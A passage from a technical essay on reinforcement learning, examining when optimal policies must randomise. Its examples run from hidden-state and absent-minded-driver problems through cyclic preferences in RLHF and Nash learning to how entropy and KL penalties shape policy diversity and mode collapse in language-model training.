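Thresholds on expected returns do not fully solve the same-direction task. Suppose the agent may start in any cell, and all four straight policies are acceptable. An agent that picks a direction at random at the start and keeps to it has an occupancy that is a mixture of the four. Some memoryless policy has the same occupancy but picks a new direction at random as it goes, so it changes direction during its runs. The thresholds must accept this policy too. The task requires the agent to keep one direction throughout a run, but the occupancy measure does not show whether it did.

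Thresholds divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones without ranking them within each group. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying a goal by the rankings they can produce over all memoryless policies, including stochastic ones. The 17 include arbitrary functions of the occupancy measure and arbitrary functions of a single expected return. A function of a single expected return can, for example, rank policies by how close their expected return is to a target, which a Markov reward usually cannot do.

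Subramani and colleagues find no formalism that is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise with current methods. Functions of a single expected return, rewards that depend on a finite record of the past, and long-run average rewards can each express some task that the other two cannot. Some formalisms can express every task that those ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these more expressive formalisms is tractable to optimise in general.

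## Can an agent with a Markov reward still need a stochastic policy?

An agent with a Markov reward can still need a stochastic policy. The proofs that some deterministic policy is always optimal assume, among other things, that the agent sees the state and that nothing reacts to its policy. If either assumption fails, the best policy may have to randomise. In such cases, the randomness isn't evidence that a Markov reward can't express the goal, because a Markov reward defines the goal.

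### Hidden state

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look identical to the agent. Action A always leads to the first state and action B to the second. Moving to the other state gives a reward of R, and staying put gives −R. An agent that saw the state would switch at every step, but one that can't see it and has no memory can choose only the probability p of taking A.

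Suppose that R = 1, γ = 0.9 and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. The first step then pays 0 on average, whatever p is. From the second step onwards, the agent earns 1 if its action differs from its previous one and loses 1 if it repeats itself. Two independent draws differ with probability 2p(1−p), so the expected reward per step is 4p(1−p) − 1, which equals −(2p−1)². The discount weights of these steps add up to 9, so

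V(p) = −9(2p−1)².

| Policy | What the agent needs | Expected discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, or always B | Nothing | −9 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | Nothing | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | Memory of its last action, or a clock | 9 |
| Always switch | Sight of the state | 10 |

For an agent that can't see the state and has no memory, the coin toss is the only optimal policy. A Markov reward can therefore guarantee the coin toss here, which it can't do for an agent that sees the state. Singh and colleagues point out that the gain from randomising can be arbitrarily large, since R can be. They give the best memoryless policy a value of 0, which is slightly too low if the agent always starts in the second state. In that case, the agent should take A with probability 0.528, for a total of 0.028.

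An agent with memory doesn't need a stochastic policy. An agent that alternates loses at most once, and no agent that doesn't know its starting state can do better on average. More generally, an agent with memory can track the probability of each state from its past observations and actions. It can treat these probabilities as a state it observes, and some deterministic policy based on them is optimal. Singh and colleagues consider stochastic memoryless policies because this tracking takes a lot of computation and usually relies on strong assumptions, such as knowing the number of states in advance.

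When state is hidden, there is also no guarantee that one policy is best from every starting point. In another of their examples, the agent's choice of action matters under only one observation. Choosing action A more often under that observation raises the value of a second observation and lowers the value of a third.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a smaller problem with the same structure. A driver is planning his way home from a bar. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he takes neither, he ends up at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

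If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1−p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

4p(1−p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

| Probability of continuing | First exit | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, for a payoff of 4/3. Without randomising, he can get at most 1.

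The payoff is linear in the probabilities of the three outcomes, just as value is linear on K, but the driver can't choose these probabilities freely. As p runs from 0 to 1, they trace a curve between the two deterministic plans. If he tossed a coin at the bar to choose between those plans, the probabilities would lie on the straight line between them, where he never gets home and the payoff is never above 1. The curve bends away from that line, towards the outcome where he gets home, so a linear payoff can be highest partway along it. The same thing happens in the example with two hidden states. The underlying process still has its polytope K, with "always switch" at one corner, but a memoryless agent that can't see the state can reach only a curve through K.

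The payoff is curved because it contains a product of probabilities, as in the two-door environment. If the driver could tell the intersections apart and continued with probability p at the first and q at the second, his payoff would be 4p − 3pq. This is linear in each probability when the other is fixed, and it reaches 4 when he always continues at the first and always exits at the second. Because he can't tell them apart, q must equal p, so the product pq becomes p².

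Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a 1957 result by Isbell, that even if an agent forgets, some deterministic plan is optimal unless the same decision can come up twice in one run without the agent noticing. If each decision comes up at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one decision while the others stay fixed, so one can replace random choices with deterministic ones, decision by decision, without lowering the payoff. They also prove a converse: if a decision can recur unnoticed, randomising is strictly better for some payoffs. The agent with two hidden states therefore needs only a clock, because no step number comes up twice.

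Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because the driver seems to have reason to change his plan on the road. Under the best plan, he reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so at any intersection he should believe with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. If he recalculates the best p from this belief, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations when planning and when on the road differ but do not conflict.

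The conflict disappears if he chooses only what to do now and takes his behaviour at the other intersection as given. Continuing is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. He has no reason to abandon the plan, but also no reason to prefer one action over the other. The same kind of tie made every policy in the fork optimal for the gradient reward, but here p = 2/3 is the only optimal choice when the driver chooses a whole plan.

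### Opponents and uncertain models

In a game, an agent's results depend on what the other player does. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studies two-player games with states, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each state and pair of actions has a fixed reward. He judges a policy by its result against the opponent that is worst for it.

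In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the agent's expected reward against each of the opponent's three moves is linear in the agent's probabilities. The value the agent can guarantee is the smallest of these three expected rewards, so it is concave, like the max-min goals with several people. Playing each move with equal probability guarantees 0, while any deterministic policy guarantees only −1.

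Against a fixed opponent, the agent faces an ordinary decision process again. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns 0.25 per round, and no mixture earns more. A deterministic policy is also enough when the players take turns, as in backgammon, because the agent doesn't have to guess the opponent's current move.

Littman tested this in a simple soccer game on a 4×5 grid. He trained two policies with Q-learning, which looks for deterministic policies, and two with a variant called minimax-Q, which computes the mixture of actions with the best worst-case result in each state. With each method, he trained one policy against random play and the other against a learner using the same method. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The table shows the percentage of completed games that each policy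 won.

| Policy | Against random play | Against a hand-built policy | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0 |

The deterministic policies never scored against their challengers, because every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. Yet one deterministic policy did best against the fixed, hand-built policy, a result Littman attributes to luck. The minimax-Q policies should have broken even against any challenger but did not, so they had not finished learning.

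Such a case can be described as a nonlinear goal or as an ordinary reward with an opponent, and the choice is partly a matter of convention. In a game with one state, the value that a policy guarantees is a concave function of that policy. Zahavy and colleagues do the reverse, rewriting a concave goal as a game against a player who chooses the costs.

The same reasoning applies to robust decision processes, in which the agent is unsure how its environment works and judges a policy by its value under the worst model it considers possible. Suppose that in one model of the fork, "left" leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and "right" leads to a state that gives no reward, while in a second model the two destinations are swapped. At γ = 0.9, going left with probability p has a normalised value of 0.9p in the first model and 0.9(1−p) in the second. Choosing between left and right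 with equal probability therefore guarantees a value of 0.45, whereas any deterministic policy has a worst-case value of 0.

Randomising helps here only if the worst-case model cannot depend on the action the agent takes. If it could, every policy would guarantee only 0. If the agent instead gave the first model a probability of 0.6 and maximised expected value, the value would again be linear in p, and the agent should always go left.

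Randomising can still help in longer problems. There, a policy has a different occupancy measure under each model, so its guaranteed value is not a score on a single polytope. But if an agent picks a deterministic policy at random at the start, its value under each model is linear in the probabilities of picking each policy, so its guaranteed value is concave in those probabilities.

### Cyclic preferences

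A related argument has become important in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give each answer a score, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

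If preferences are cyclic, no reward model can score the preferred answer higher in every pair. Suppose people prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each 60% of the time. The model would have to score the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, which is impossible.

Groups can have such preferences even if every member is consistent. If a third of people rank the answers 1-2-3, a third 2-3-1 and a third 3-1-2, then 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by two to one.

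Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose dropping the scores and looking for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any rival policy. In the 60% example, a policy that always gives the first answer wins only 40% of the time against one that always gives the third. The uniform mixture wins 50% of the time against every answer, because (50 + 60 + 40)/3 = 50. No policy can guarantee more, because a rival using the same policy would win half the time.

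A Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly spread comparisons would give all three answers the same score. Every policy would then be optimal, including the uniform mixture.

Munos and colleagues give an example in which the symmetry is slightly off. Three groups of people each care about one pair of answers and are indifferent about the others. If the groups' shares are 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3%, the policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives the first answer, even though people prefer the second to the first 66% of the time. The Nash policy gives the first two answers with probability 0.343 each and the third with probability 0.313. If the first group grows to just over a third, the reward-maximising policy switches to always giving the second answer, while the Nash policy barely changes.

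They believe the mixture better reflects the diversity of preferences, but that is a judgement about how to treat disagreement and doesn't follow from the mathematics. In their summarisation experiment, a larger language model acting as judge preferred one Nash-trained model to the reward-trained one about 60% of the time. They say the experiments were not meant to show which approach is better, partly because the two used different learned models of preference.

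Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give exact conditions for the case without ties. A reward can score the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. A deterministic Nash policy exists if and only if one answer beats all the others. The second condition can hold when the first fails. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of preferences. Always giving the fourth answer is the only equilibrium, and a reward can guarantee it, but no reward ranks all four correctly.

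Cycles can therefore occur without requiring randomness, and they require it only under a worst-case criterion. Against one fixed rival that always gives the first answer, always giving the third would be optimal. Randomising also doesn't help if the other player sees your answer before replying, as in some of the methods that *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) reviews. In the 60% example, the second player can always pick the answer that wins 60% of the time, so the first player wins 40% of the time with or without randomising.

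Some objections to reward models concern only the Bradley–Terry formula. In another example by Liu and colleagues, two people rank three answers 1-2-3 and three people rank them 3-1-2. The third answer beats each of the others by three votes to two, but the fitted reward is highest for the first, which has the best average rank. The majority preferences contain no cycle, so a reward of 3 for the third answer, 2 for the first and 1 for the second would agree with every majority.

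Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles are almost certain when there are many answers, and conclude that reward models will usually misrepresent human preferences. In their main model, each answer i has a weight λᵢ within fixed limits, and a fixed number of people rank the answers at random, favouring those with higher weights. The theorem is correct, but it is about the people who rank the answers rather than the whole population. A randomly chosen person prefers answer i to answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of ln λᵢ. This reward fits the population perfectly, and the cycles arise because only a few people rank very many answers.

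Measured cycles are less common. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested language models as judges of long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Some of these cycles may be judging errors, since *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. If a cycle is an error, a policy that mixes over it sometimes gives people worse answers for no benefit.

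Later researchers have mostly kept the objection to scalar rewards and looked for better ways to compute the equilibrium. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) does this for language models, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented one such method, Direct Nash Optimization. In each round, an answer's reward is its win rate against the current policy. In the 60% example, if the policy gives the three answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, their rewards are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.51. The third answer has the highest reward, but once the policy favours it, the second answer will have the highest. If the policy gives all three with equal probability, each has a reward of 0.50. As with convex goals,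 the convergence guarantee applies to the mixture of policies from all rounds.

Tsai and colleagues tested a practical version that keeps a single policy and lacks this guarantee. Over three rounds, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, adjusted for answer length. These were single runs, and GPT-4o was also the teacher and the judge. They compared variants of the training procedure but did not vary whether cycles were present, so the gain does not show that randomising helped.

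### What an observer can infer from random behaviour

An observer can't tell from random behaviour alone whether the agent needs to randomise. Random behaviour also comes from exploration, ties between actions, and training that adds a bonus for randomness. Littman's learners, for example, explored by taking a uniformly random action 20% of the time during training.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a language model whose preferences seem cyclic (A over B, B over C and C over A) may be switching between several consistent rankings. A separate reward could represent each ranking, although no single reward matches the combined choices.

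An observer who can retrain the agent can learn more by adding a small reward for one action or outcome. Suppose an agent in the fork goes left half the time, and the observer adds 0.01 per step in L. If L and R were tied under a Markov reward, the agent should now always go left. If the goal is to maximize the score −(d(L) − 0.45)², the best probability of going left rises only from 0.5 to about 0.506. If the goal is to maximize the smaller of the two occupancies, the best probability stays at exactly 0.5.

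A small shift still doesn't prove that the goal is nonlinear, because the agent with two hidden states also responds gradually. A bonus of 0.01 for each use of A raises its best probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.501. To rule out hidden states as the explanation, the observer would have to show the agent the state, or give it a clock, and check whether it still does better by randomising.

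## What changes when training adds an entropy or KL term?

Many training methods add a bonus for randomness to a Markov reward. With this bonus, a stochastic policy can be the only optimum, and any policy that gives every action a positive probability is the only optimum for some Markov reward. This doesn't contradict the theorem about deterministic policies, which applies to agents that maximise a Markov reward alone.

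Researchers often add the bonus as a training aid. Belomestny and colleagues write that it encourages exploration and reduces the risk of settling on a poor deterministic policy. But if the bonus remains until the end of training, it also changes which policy is best.

### The entropy-regularised optimum

The bonus is the entropy of the agent's action choice in the current state, times a weight α > 0. This entropy is the average of −ln π(a|s), so the agent maximises

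J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − α ln π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ].

Suppose first that the agent makes a single choice, in which action a is worth Q(a). Let Z = Σₐ exp(Q(a)/α) and π\*(a) = exp(Q(a)/α)/Z. Then Q(a) = α ln π\*(a) + α ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − α Σₐ π(a) ln π(a) = α ln Z − α KL(π‖π\*).

The last term vanishes only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimum.

In longer problems, the value of an action includes future bonuses, and a smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one:

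Q\*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V\*(s′), and V\*(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q\*(s,a)/α).

These equations have exactly one solution, because the smoothed maximum, like the ordinary one, never magnifies an error in Q\*. The optimal policy is π\*(a|s) = exp((Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s))/α), which is proportional to exp(Q\*(s,a)/α) in each state. To check this, rearrange the equations to

r(s,a) = V\*(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V\*(s′) + α ln π\*(a|s)

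and add up the rewards and bonuses along a run. The V\* terms cancel as they did in the proof from action values, which leaves

J(π) = E[ V\*(s₀) ] − α E[ Σₜ γᵗ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π\*(·|sₜ)) ].

A policy is therefore optimal exactly when it has the same action probabilities as π\* in every state it visits.

An exponential is never zero, so the optimal policy gives every available action a positive probability. In the fork with a reward of 1 per step in L, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the agent goes left with probability 0.9999, and no finite reward makes "always left" optimal. This reverses the limitation, because no finite reward can now make a deterministic policy optimal when the agent has a choice of actions.

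### A reward for any fully stochastic policy

Any policy π̂ that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for the reward r(s,a) = α ln π̂(a|s). With this reward, V\* = 0 in every state solves the equations above, because Q\*(s,a) is then α ln π̂(a|s) and the smoothed maximum is α ln Σₐ π̂(a|s) = α ln 1 = 0. The optimal policy, exp(Q\*/α), is therefore π̂. Its regularised value is zero from every state, and a policy that differs from π̂ in a state it visits has a negative value.

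For the earlier 70/30 target, α = 1 gives the same rewards as in the matching example, −0.357 and −1.204. In the table, these rewards stay fixed and only the weight on entropy during training changes.

| Weight on entropy | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 |
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.604 |

The same Markov reward leads to five different policies, so a reward determines behaviour only together with a rule for optimising it. Lemma 1 concerns one such rule, maximising expected total reward.

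### Why this is not a counterexample

The bonus −α ln π(a|s) depends on the agent's policy, so the reward plus the bonus is not a Markov reward. In terms of occupancies, the normalised objective is

Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) − α Σ d(s,a) ln( d(s,a) / Σₐ′ d(s,a′) ).

The second term is concave in d. Milosevic and Scherf use its negative as the convex function that determines how far a training update may move. The whole objective is strictly concave on K, because mixing two occupancies raises the entropy term above the weighted average of their separate values unless their policies agree in every state that both visit. Policies that agree in this way start in the same states and then visit the same states, so they have the same occupancy. The regularised agent therefore has a concave goal, and some concave goals have only stochastic optima.

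Replacing π in the bonus with the optimal policy π\* produces a Markov reward, r − α ln π\*. This is the gradient reward at the optimum, and as before, every policy has the same expected return under it. In the 70/30 example, it is 0 for both actions. The bonus can keep the agent's probability at 0.7 only because it changes whenever the policy changes.

The changing bonus also makes the optimum less sensitive to errors. If the two actions in the fork differ in reward by 0.01 and α = 1, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.5025, whereas without the bonus it would always take that action.

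A serious drawback of the log-policy reward is that the designer must already know the policy to write down the reward. In the fork, the entropy bonus produces an even split with no reward at all, but only because one action leads to each side. Suppose the start state had a second action that also led to L. The bonus alone would then give each of the three actions a probability of 1/3, and the agent would go to L two times in three. To restore the even split, the designer would have to work out that the two actions leading to L need a probability of 1/4 each, and reward them accordingly.

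The regularised objective also need not rank policies as the goal does. Suppose the goal in the 70/30 example is to minimise the squared distance from the target. Both objectives then have the same best policy, but they order other policies differently. Taking the first action with probability 0.88 gives a squared distance of 0.065, compared with 0.080 for probability 0.5, so 0.88 is better under the goal. Its regularised value is lower, though, at −0.091 compared with −0.087.

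### KL penalties in language-model training

When developers fine-tune a language model with a reward, they often penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. If π(y) is the probability of giving answer y to some prompt, the objective is

E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a lemma that splits this penalty in the same way as the earlier KL score for matching a target, into an entropy bonus of weight β and an additional fixed reward of β ln π_ref(y). Adding that reward to r in the earlier formula gives the optimum,

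π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two answers have equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0. The table shows the optimal probability of the better answer. The last column swaps the two distributions in the KL penalty. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive the optimum for this penalty, β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

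| β | Penalty KL(π‖π_ref) | Penalty KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 1 − 4×10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.995 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the usual penalty prevents mode collapse (the loss of all but a few kinds of answer) because every answer keeps a positive probability. But at β = 0.1, the worse answer appears about once in 22,000 samples. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a value they call commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

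Some KL terms do not change the optimal policy. Many training algorithms use a KL term that compares each new policy with the one from the previous update. This term limits the size of each step but vanishes once the policy stops changing. Only a penalty relative to a fixed reference policy has the effect shown in the table.

### Reward maximisation or distribution matching?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that training with a KL penalty should be described as matching a distribution, not maximising reward. They first consider a model trained only to maximise reward. If a single text has the highest reward, the optimal model produces only that text. More exploration or a more accurate reward would not prevent this, since even a perfect reward has this optimum.

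With the KL penalty, the objective equals a constant minus β KL(π‖π\*), so maximising it brings the model as close as possible to π\*. In Bayesian terms, the reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior.

They then offer what they call a double dissociation. Maximising reward without a divergence term produces degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without maximising reward work well. One such method, Generative Distributional Control, minimises the KL divergence with its arguments reversed and obtains comparable results. They infer that KL-regularised training succeeds because it minimises a divergence.

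The identity in the argument is exact. Each reward defines a target, but each target π\* that gives every answer a positive probability is also the optimum for the reward β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to make a chosen mixture of two distributions the exact optimum. The algebra alone therefore can't show that one description is better. Korbak and colleagues are right that the penalised reward depends on the policy, so the task is not to maximise a fixed reward. Whether it still counts as reinforcement learning is a question of terminology, and Belomestny and colleagues include such objectives in their survey of the field.

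The double dissociation is weaker than the identity. If several texts share the highest reward, a diverse model can be optimal without any penalty. Some researchers now omit the penalty when training reasoning models because they consider it too conservative, so in practice its absence does not always ruin a model. Generative Distributional Control also needs a target that reflects people's preferences. Its success shows that developers can use preferences without maximising a reward, but not that the reward contributes little when they do maximise one.

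Matching a distribution doesn't guarantee diversity either. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, a model that matches its target perfectly gives the same answer 99.995% of the time. The matching view is useful because a developer can calculate this target before training and decide whether they want it.

Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't yet explain why, in experiments, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π_ref) during training. The formula for the optimum partly explains this. For small departures from the reference model, the gain in reward is about σ√(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. But this approximation relates the optima for different values of β, and a single training run need not pass through them.

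### Does the lost diversity come from the optimum?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites several studies in which this training raised a model's success rate on a single attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, sometimes below the original model's.

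For any positive β, the optimum keeps two correct answers in the same ratio as the reference model, because their equal rewards cancel when one probability is divided by the other. It therefore doesn't predict that one correct answer will crowd out the others. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers. In one of his examples, three correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones have 0.25 each. In the limit, the correct answers have probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. If β is exactly zero, every way of dividing the probability among the correct answers is optimal, and even a tiny penalty is enough to select one.

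GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself causes collapse, even with perfect optimisation. This is right when rewards differ by much more than β, or when one answer is already much more probable under the reference model. In one of their examples, the better of two good answers has a reward of 1 and the more familiar one has a reward of 0.75. The optimal policy gives the better answer more probability if β is below about 0.13, and the familiar one more if β is above that.

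One of their own experiments suggests a different cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model already preferred. With equal rewards, the optimum would have kept the original ratio between the two numbers, so 2 could not have become more likely than 1. The runs that settled on 2 therefore had not reached the optimum, and neither had those that settled on 1, unless the original model almost never gave a 2.

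A trained model can miss its target because it can't represent the target, or because training doesn't find the best distribution it can represent. Dymetman studies both failures in a model small enough for exact calculation. The model writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The model sees only the middle token when it chooses the last one, so it can't reproduce the target. The target's entropy is about 2.0.

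| 1/β | Entropy after training | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The model's inability to represent the target, which is Dymetman's main explanation for the collapse, accounts for only part of it. To be correct every time, the model must be able to infer the first token from the middle one, which limits it to at most three of the nine correct sequences. By copying each token, it could still produce 000, 111 and 222 in the proportions of the original model. That policy would be as accurate as always producing 000 and closer to the reference model, so it has a higher score for every β above zero. The fall from three sequences to one is therefore a failure of training. Dymetman also reports that a model that can represent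 the target still collapses when β is small, even with exact gradients.

Increasing β can delay the collapse, but it can also reduce accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tested a relatively large β of 0.04 in mathematical training and found that it delayed the collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also finds that the penalty preserves diversity but lowers training accuracy somewhat, and that it helps only if the original model is reasonably capable. In the experiments of *ARMOR* (2026), a larger β sharply reduced KL(π‖π_ref), the divergence in the penalty, but KL(π_ref‖π) fell much more slowly. KL(π_ref‖π) is large when a model stops giving answers that the reference model gives, so a low penalty does not show that the model has kept those answers.

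### Objectives meant to preserve diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the optimal policy is diverse. Every answer above a quality threshold receives the reward of one common, good answer, plus β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than that answer under the reference model. Suppose two correct answers have a reward of 1 and the reference model gives one of them 15 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1, the rarer answer's reward rises to 1.27, and the optimal policy gives both equally often. An agent that maximised this modified reward without the KL penalty would always give the rarer answer.

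With this change, many runs of the 1-or-2 experiment gave the two numbers almost equally often. The results for open-ended questions are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and counted how many functionally different answers it gave. The original model averaged 4.01, the model trained with a standard algorithm 3.96, and the models trained with the two versions of their method 4.14 and 4.62, all with standard errors of about 0.25. On this measure, the standard algorithm caused no clear loss, and only the higher-scoring version of their method showed a noticeable gain. All the trained models were less diverse than the original when diversity was measured by how much the answers differed in meaning.

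Other methods choose the target distribution first and then train the model to match it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) targets the reference model restricted to correct answers, the same distribution as in Dymetman's limit. It matches this target using a family of divergences that can favour either precision or coverage. On a benchmark of formal proofs in Lean, the method had the highest coverage of those compared.

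*FlowRL* (2025) trains a model to match a distribution derived from the rewards. On mathematics benchmarks, it reports average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, two common reward-maximising algorithms. *GFlowRL* (2026), which develops the approach for larger models, describes the aim as sampling answers in proportion to their reward. Higher benchmark scores are consistent with better exploration, but they don't measure how varied the final answers are.

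*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) starts from the KL divergence that penalises missing answers. This divergence is intractable because it requires samples from the target, so the method builds a small target from each group of answers the current model produces. It can therefore even out the probabilities of answers that still appear, but not those of answers the model has stopped giving, because they are not in the group.

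*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. Taken literally, this objective has the same value for every policy that gives all outcomes a positive probability, because the probabilities cancel and leave the sum of all rewards. The method works if each update treats the scaled rewards as fixed. With rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, an agent that chooses evenly gets scaled rewards of 1.4 and 0.6, so the update shifts probability towards the first outcome. At probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, both scaled rewards are 1 and the update favours neither outcome.

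*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that penalties based on either order of the KL divergence, or on the related, symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence, all fail to prevent collapse. It attributes the usual penalty's failure to the target that training settles on, which is the exponential formula above. The demonstration uses a network with 24 parameters, which illustrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it causes collapse in full-sized language models.

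## Could any expected-utility objective express a goal that requires randomness?

In the guarantee sense, no expected-utility objective can express a goal that requires randomness. If an agent that maximises expected utility has a best policy, at least one best policy is deterministic, even when utility depends on everything that happened during a run. Letting rewards depend on history therefore solves some of the earlier problems, but it still can't require the even split in the fork. The way to avoid this limit is to make the use of chance part of the outcome or the action.

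### Rewards on whole histories

A history is the full sequence of states and actions in a run. Suppose a utility function u gives each history h a number, which need not be a sum of Markov rewards. The agent maximises

U(π) = Σₕ P(h|π) u(h),

where P(h|π) is the probability that policy π produces h. (For infinite runs, the sum becomes an integral.) U is usually not linear in the occupancy measure, but it is linear in the probabilities of the histories.

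Bowling and colleagues turn any such utility into a reward by rewarding each step with the change in utility it causes. If step t follows history h, the reward is u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is h extended by t. Over a run, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the utility of the empty history. The agent generally can't work out this reward from its latest observation alone, because the reward depends on the whole history.

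An agent with such a reward never needs to randomise. Suppose that before the run starts, it draws an action for every history it might face, using the probabilities its policy π prescribes. It records these actions in a list, then follows the list during the run. Each possible list is a deterministic policy that may use memory, and U(π) is the average utility of these lists, weighted by their probabilities. An average can't exceed every number in it, so at least one list is at least as good as π.

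This gives a sharper test than the one for Markov rewards. A reward on histories can guarantee a goal exactly when some deterministic policy, with or without memory, is best for the goal. Every reward that has an optimal policy has a deterministic optimal policy, so if no deterministic policy is best for the goal, no reward can guarantee it. If some deterministic policy is best, the reward can be 0 for the action that policy takes after each history and −1 for any other action. Every optimal policy then follows that policy throughout, and so produces the same histories with the same probabilities.

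### Fixed sequences and the fork

The test distinguishes two goals that look alike if we consider only memoryless policies. One is the earlier 70/30 target, with one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5. A deterministic memoryless policy either always or never takes the first action, so no Markov reward guarantees a frequency of 0.7.

A deterministic policy that varies with time can meet the target exactly. The steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so a sequence of actions works like a number written in binary. In binary, 0.7 is 0.1011001100…, and the agent can follow the sequence

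1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …

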